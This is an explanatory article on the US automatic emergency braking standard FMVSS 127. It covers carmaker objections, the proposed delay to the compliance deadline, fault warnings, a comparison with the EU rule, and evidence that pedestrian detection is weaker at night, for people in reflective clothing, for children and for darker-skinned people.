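Carmakers mainly object that the standard requires more than current technology can do. The Alliance pointed to NHTSA's own tests, in which cars failed more than a quarter of the pedestrian runs at 16 km/h and none avoided the dummy every time at 65 km/h in the dark. NHTSA replied that one car in its 2023 research had passed every pedestrian test, even though it cost less than the average car and its maker had not designed it to meet the standard. The two accounts are hard to reconcile unless they refer to different sets of tests. NHTSA also argued that the law allows it to set standards that force carmakers to improve their technology.

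Toyota and Volkswagen wanted NHTSA to accept contact at up to 10 km/h. The agency estimated that this would cause 2,192 more minor injuries, 31 moderate ones, three serious ones and one death a year. Even at an impact speed below 8 km/h (5 mph), a pedestrian has a 75% chance of a minor injury. These figures are a good reason to require cars to avoid contact altogether.

NHTSA's answer to the objection about phantom detections was weaker. Carmakers fear that a system sensitive enough to pass every test run will also brake when nothing is there, and that the car behind will run into it. The agency called this speculative because the companies had supplied no data showing an increase in needless braking. But it had no data of its own and assumed that the rate would stay the same. It said that it could use recalls to deal with dangerous cases, and that the standard's benefits were 17 to 21 times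 its costs, leaving a wide margin for error. That margin is reassuring about the overall balance of benefits and costs, but it does not show how often a car that meets the standard would brake for a shadow.

### The deadline and the court case

On 17 January 2025, three days before the change of administration, the Alliance asked a federal appeals court to review the standard. The court paused the case that February at the government's request, so that the government could review the standard, according to The National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*. The case is still pending.

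On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed giving large carmakers until September 2031 to comply and small ones until September 2032. In NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, agency head Jonathan Morrison says the technology "has not progressed as much as expected". Despite the title, the extension is still a proposal, open for comment for 60 days after official publication. The 2029 deadline applies until NHTSA adopts the extension. The agency is also requesting data on needless braking, which it largely lacked in 2024.

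The Alliance welcomed the proposal but wants changes to the standard itself. *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) reports that Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, called the delay unnecessary. The group finds it odd that the same government is speeding up the approval of self-driving cars, which also depend on automatic braking. The comparison is partly fair, although a robotaxi can carry sensors that would be too expensive for a family car.

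NHTSA had estimated that the standard would save at least 360 lives a year once all vehicles complied, counting people in cars as well as pedestrians. A two-year delay would mean two more years of new cars that need not meet the standard, and many of those cars would stay on the road for over a decade. Because new cars replace old ones slowly, doubling the annual estimate would overstate the deaths the delay would cause in those two years.

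Consumer ratings could have encouraged carmakers to improve sooner, but NHTSA has delayed those as well. It had planned to add pedestrian braking to its five-star programme for the 2026 model year, but postponed this by a year after carmakers complained that it had not published the test procedures, according to Claims Journal's *NHTSA Agrees to Industry Request to Delay New Car Rating Updates* (2025).

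### A warning light for faults the car has found

Standard 127 requires the automatic emergency braking system to detect malfunctions, including a loss of performance caused solely by an obstructed sensor. If the system detects one, or reduces its own performance below the required level, it must show the driver a warning light. The car may then limit automatic braking or switch it off.

Carmakers objected that the standard does not define a malfunction. The Alliance wanted a list of faults with a test for each. NHTSA replied that any list would leave out many possible faults, and that each manufacturer knows best what can go wrong with its own design. NHTSA's reasoning is sensible for hardware, since a camera and a radar fail in different ways.

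However, the agency also said that a system does not have to detect every condition that could reduce its performance. The car must report the problems it detects, but the standard sets no minimum for how many it must detect. A car with a poor monitor could therefore give fewer warnings than one with a good monitor. NHTSA said that a typical test of the warning light creates an obvious fault, such as disconnecting the system's power. Any working self-check should detect that, so passing is little evidence of how the system copes with a film of dirt or a low sun.

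The November 2026 proposal adds a procedure for checking the light. The light would have to come on within 15 seconds of the car starting or of a fault occurring on the road, according to *Сотни жизней под угрозой* (2026), an article on the Russian motoring site 110km.ru. A car at 50 km/h travels 208 metres in that time. The delay is acceptable for a broken camera, which stays broken until somebody repairs it, but far too long for glare that hides a pedestrian 30 metres ahead.

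### The European requirement

The European Union has required pedestrian braking on all new cars since July 2026 under UN Regulation No. 152, which is easier to meet than the American standard. Its pedestrian test takes place in daylight at up to 60 km/h, and above about 40 km/h the car may still hit the dummy at a reduced speed. The car may fail up to a tenth of the test runs. Like the American standard, the regulation requires a warning when the system detects a fault, such as a blinded or misaligned sensor.

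It also lets drivers switch the brake off, which Standard 127 generally forbids. Volkswagen reported that drivers of more than 30,000 cars in Europe had done so on at most about 600 of 12 million trips (less than 0.005%). NHTSA was not persuaded, because roads and driving habits differ in the United States. The European figures suggest that most drivers don't find the brake annoying enough to turn off, but the cars meet a less demanding standard.

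### Production cars at night

NHTSA reported that in its preliminary tests of 2025 models, cars had difficulty avoiding contact consistently at high speed and in low light. Its announcement gives no results for individual models. In a smaller comparison reported by Automotive Testing Technology International, three 2024 production cars with radar, ordinary cameras or both passed all the daytime pedestrian tests but not all the night-time ones. A prototype with a thermal camera passed all the tests. A maker of thermal cameras promoted the comparison, so the prototype's success needs independent confirmation, but the production cars' failures at night match NHTSA's findings.

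Crash records show a similar weakness in the dark. In 2022, Jessica Cicchino of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by insurers, compared cars with and without pedestrian braking. Cars with it had 27% fewer pedestrian crashes overall, but she found no difference on unlit roads in the dark. The cars in her study are now fairly old, and newer ones may do better. Still, the overall figure is a poor guide to how well the systems work in the dark, when most pedestrian deaths happen.

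### Reflective clothing

Road workers wear reflective strips so that drivers notice them at night. In January 2025, IIHS published a test of whether automatic braking systems also detect people wearing these strips. Researchers drove three production cars, all 2023 models, at 40 km/h (25 mph) towards an adult dummy crossing the road. The dummy wore several outfits, including plain black clothes, white clothes and clothes with reflective strips like those road workers wear. The researchers repeated the runs without street lighting and at two levels of illumination.

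| Car | Runs in which it hit the dummy |
|---|---|
| Honda CR-V | 84% |
| Mazda CX-5 | 88% |
| Subaru Forester | one run in the whole test |

These figures combine all the outfits and lighting levels, so the strips do not explain every collision. But IIHS found that the strips made the dummy effectively invisible to the Honda and the Mazda. One plausible explanation is that bright strips break up the body's outline into shapes that are rare in a network's training data. SMIRK had similar trouble with a simulated construction worker, although in that case a separate check rejected detections that were mostly correct.

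Three models are too few to estimate how common the problem is, but the Subaru's result shows that an ordinary car on sale in 2023 could brake for people in reflective clothing. A road worker cannot tell whether an approaching car has this ability, and neither Standard 127 nor the UN regulation tests for it.

### Children and skin tone

The evidence on how age and skin tone affect detection comes mainly from research detectors. In *Bias Behind the Wheel* (2024), Xinyue Li, Zhenpeng Chen and colleagues ran eight of these detectors on 8,311 street images, after labelling the age group of 20,115 people and the skin tone of 3,513. The detectors missed children at a rate about 20 percentage points higher than adults.

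Some of this gap is probably due to children's smaller size in the image. Comparing children and adults who appear equally tall would show how much of the gap remains, so a developer would know whether to add more pictures of children to the training data or use a sharper camera.

The evidence on skin tone is less consistent. The first version of the same paper, in 2023, reported a gap of 7.5 percentage points in favour of people with lighter skin, but the final version's main findings concern age. In *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection* (2019), Benjamin Wilson, Judy Hoffman and Jamie Morgenstern compared how well detectors found lighter-skinned and darker-skinned pedestrians in the BDD100K driving images. The detectors were about five percentage points less accurate for the darker-skinned group, and neither the time of day nor partly hidden pedestrians fully explained the difference.

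None of these tests involved a production car. Many cars also have radar, which does not respond to skin colour, so the gap could be smaller on the road. But the gap could persist if the car brakes only when the camera confirms that the object is a person. Carmakers could find out by testing complete cars with dummies of different sizes and appearances, but Standard 127 gives them little reason to use any beyond its adult and child dummies.

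### A pass, a clean lens and no warning

Suppose a car has passed every test in Standard 127. It is travelling at 40 km/h on an unlit road when a worker wearing reflective strips walks across. The detector gives the worker a person score of 0.1, below its threshold of 0.3, and reports nothing. The radar registers a weak echo, but the car's software brakes for such an echo only if the camera detects a person there.

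A car travelling at 40 km/h needs 14 metres to stop if its brakes respond within half a second and slow it at 7 m/s². If the detector finds the worker only when they are ten metres away, the car hits them at about 28 km/h. If the detector never finds them, the car hits them at 40 km/h.

The warning light stays off because the lens is clean, every component has power, and the system has not reduced its own performance. The collision warning does not activate either, because it depends on the same detection. The car complies with the standard even though it does not brake automatically for the worker. If mud had covered the lens, the light might have come on and given the driver a reason to watch the road more closely.

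Some of the conditions outside the tests are easy for a car to recognise. It can measure its own speed, and above 73 km/h the standard does not require it to brake for pedestrians. It can detect rain from the wipers and calculate the sun's position from the time and its direction of travel. But drivers would soon ignore a warning light that came on during every motorway trip and every shower. Limiting the speed of the cruise control or sounding the collision warning earlier would be more useful.

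The worker in reflective strips is a harder case because the car is within the tested range of speed and light. To react, the car would need a monitor that slows it down when a radar echo has no matching camera detection. NHTSA could test for this with some dummies whose clothing the manufacturer does not know in advance. A car would pass if it avoided the dummy or warned the driver early enough to stop. The test would also need runs on an empty road, because otherwise a car that warned all the time would pass.
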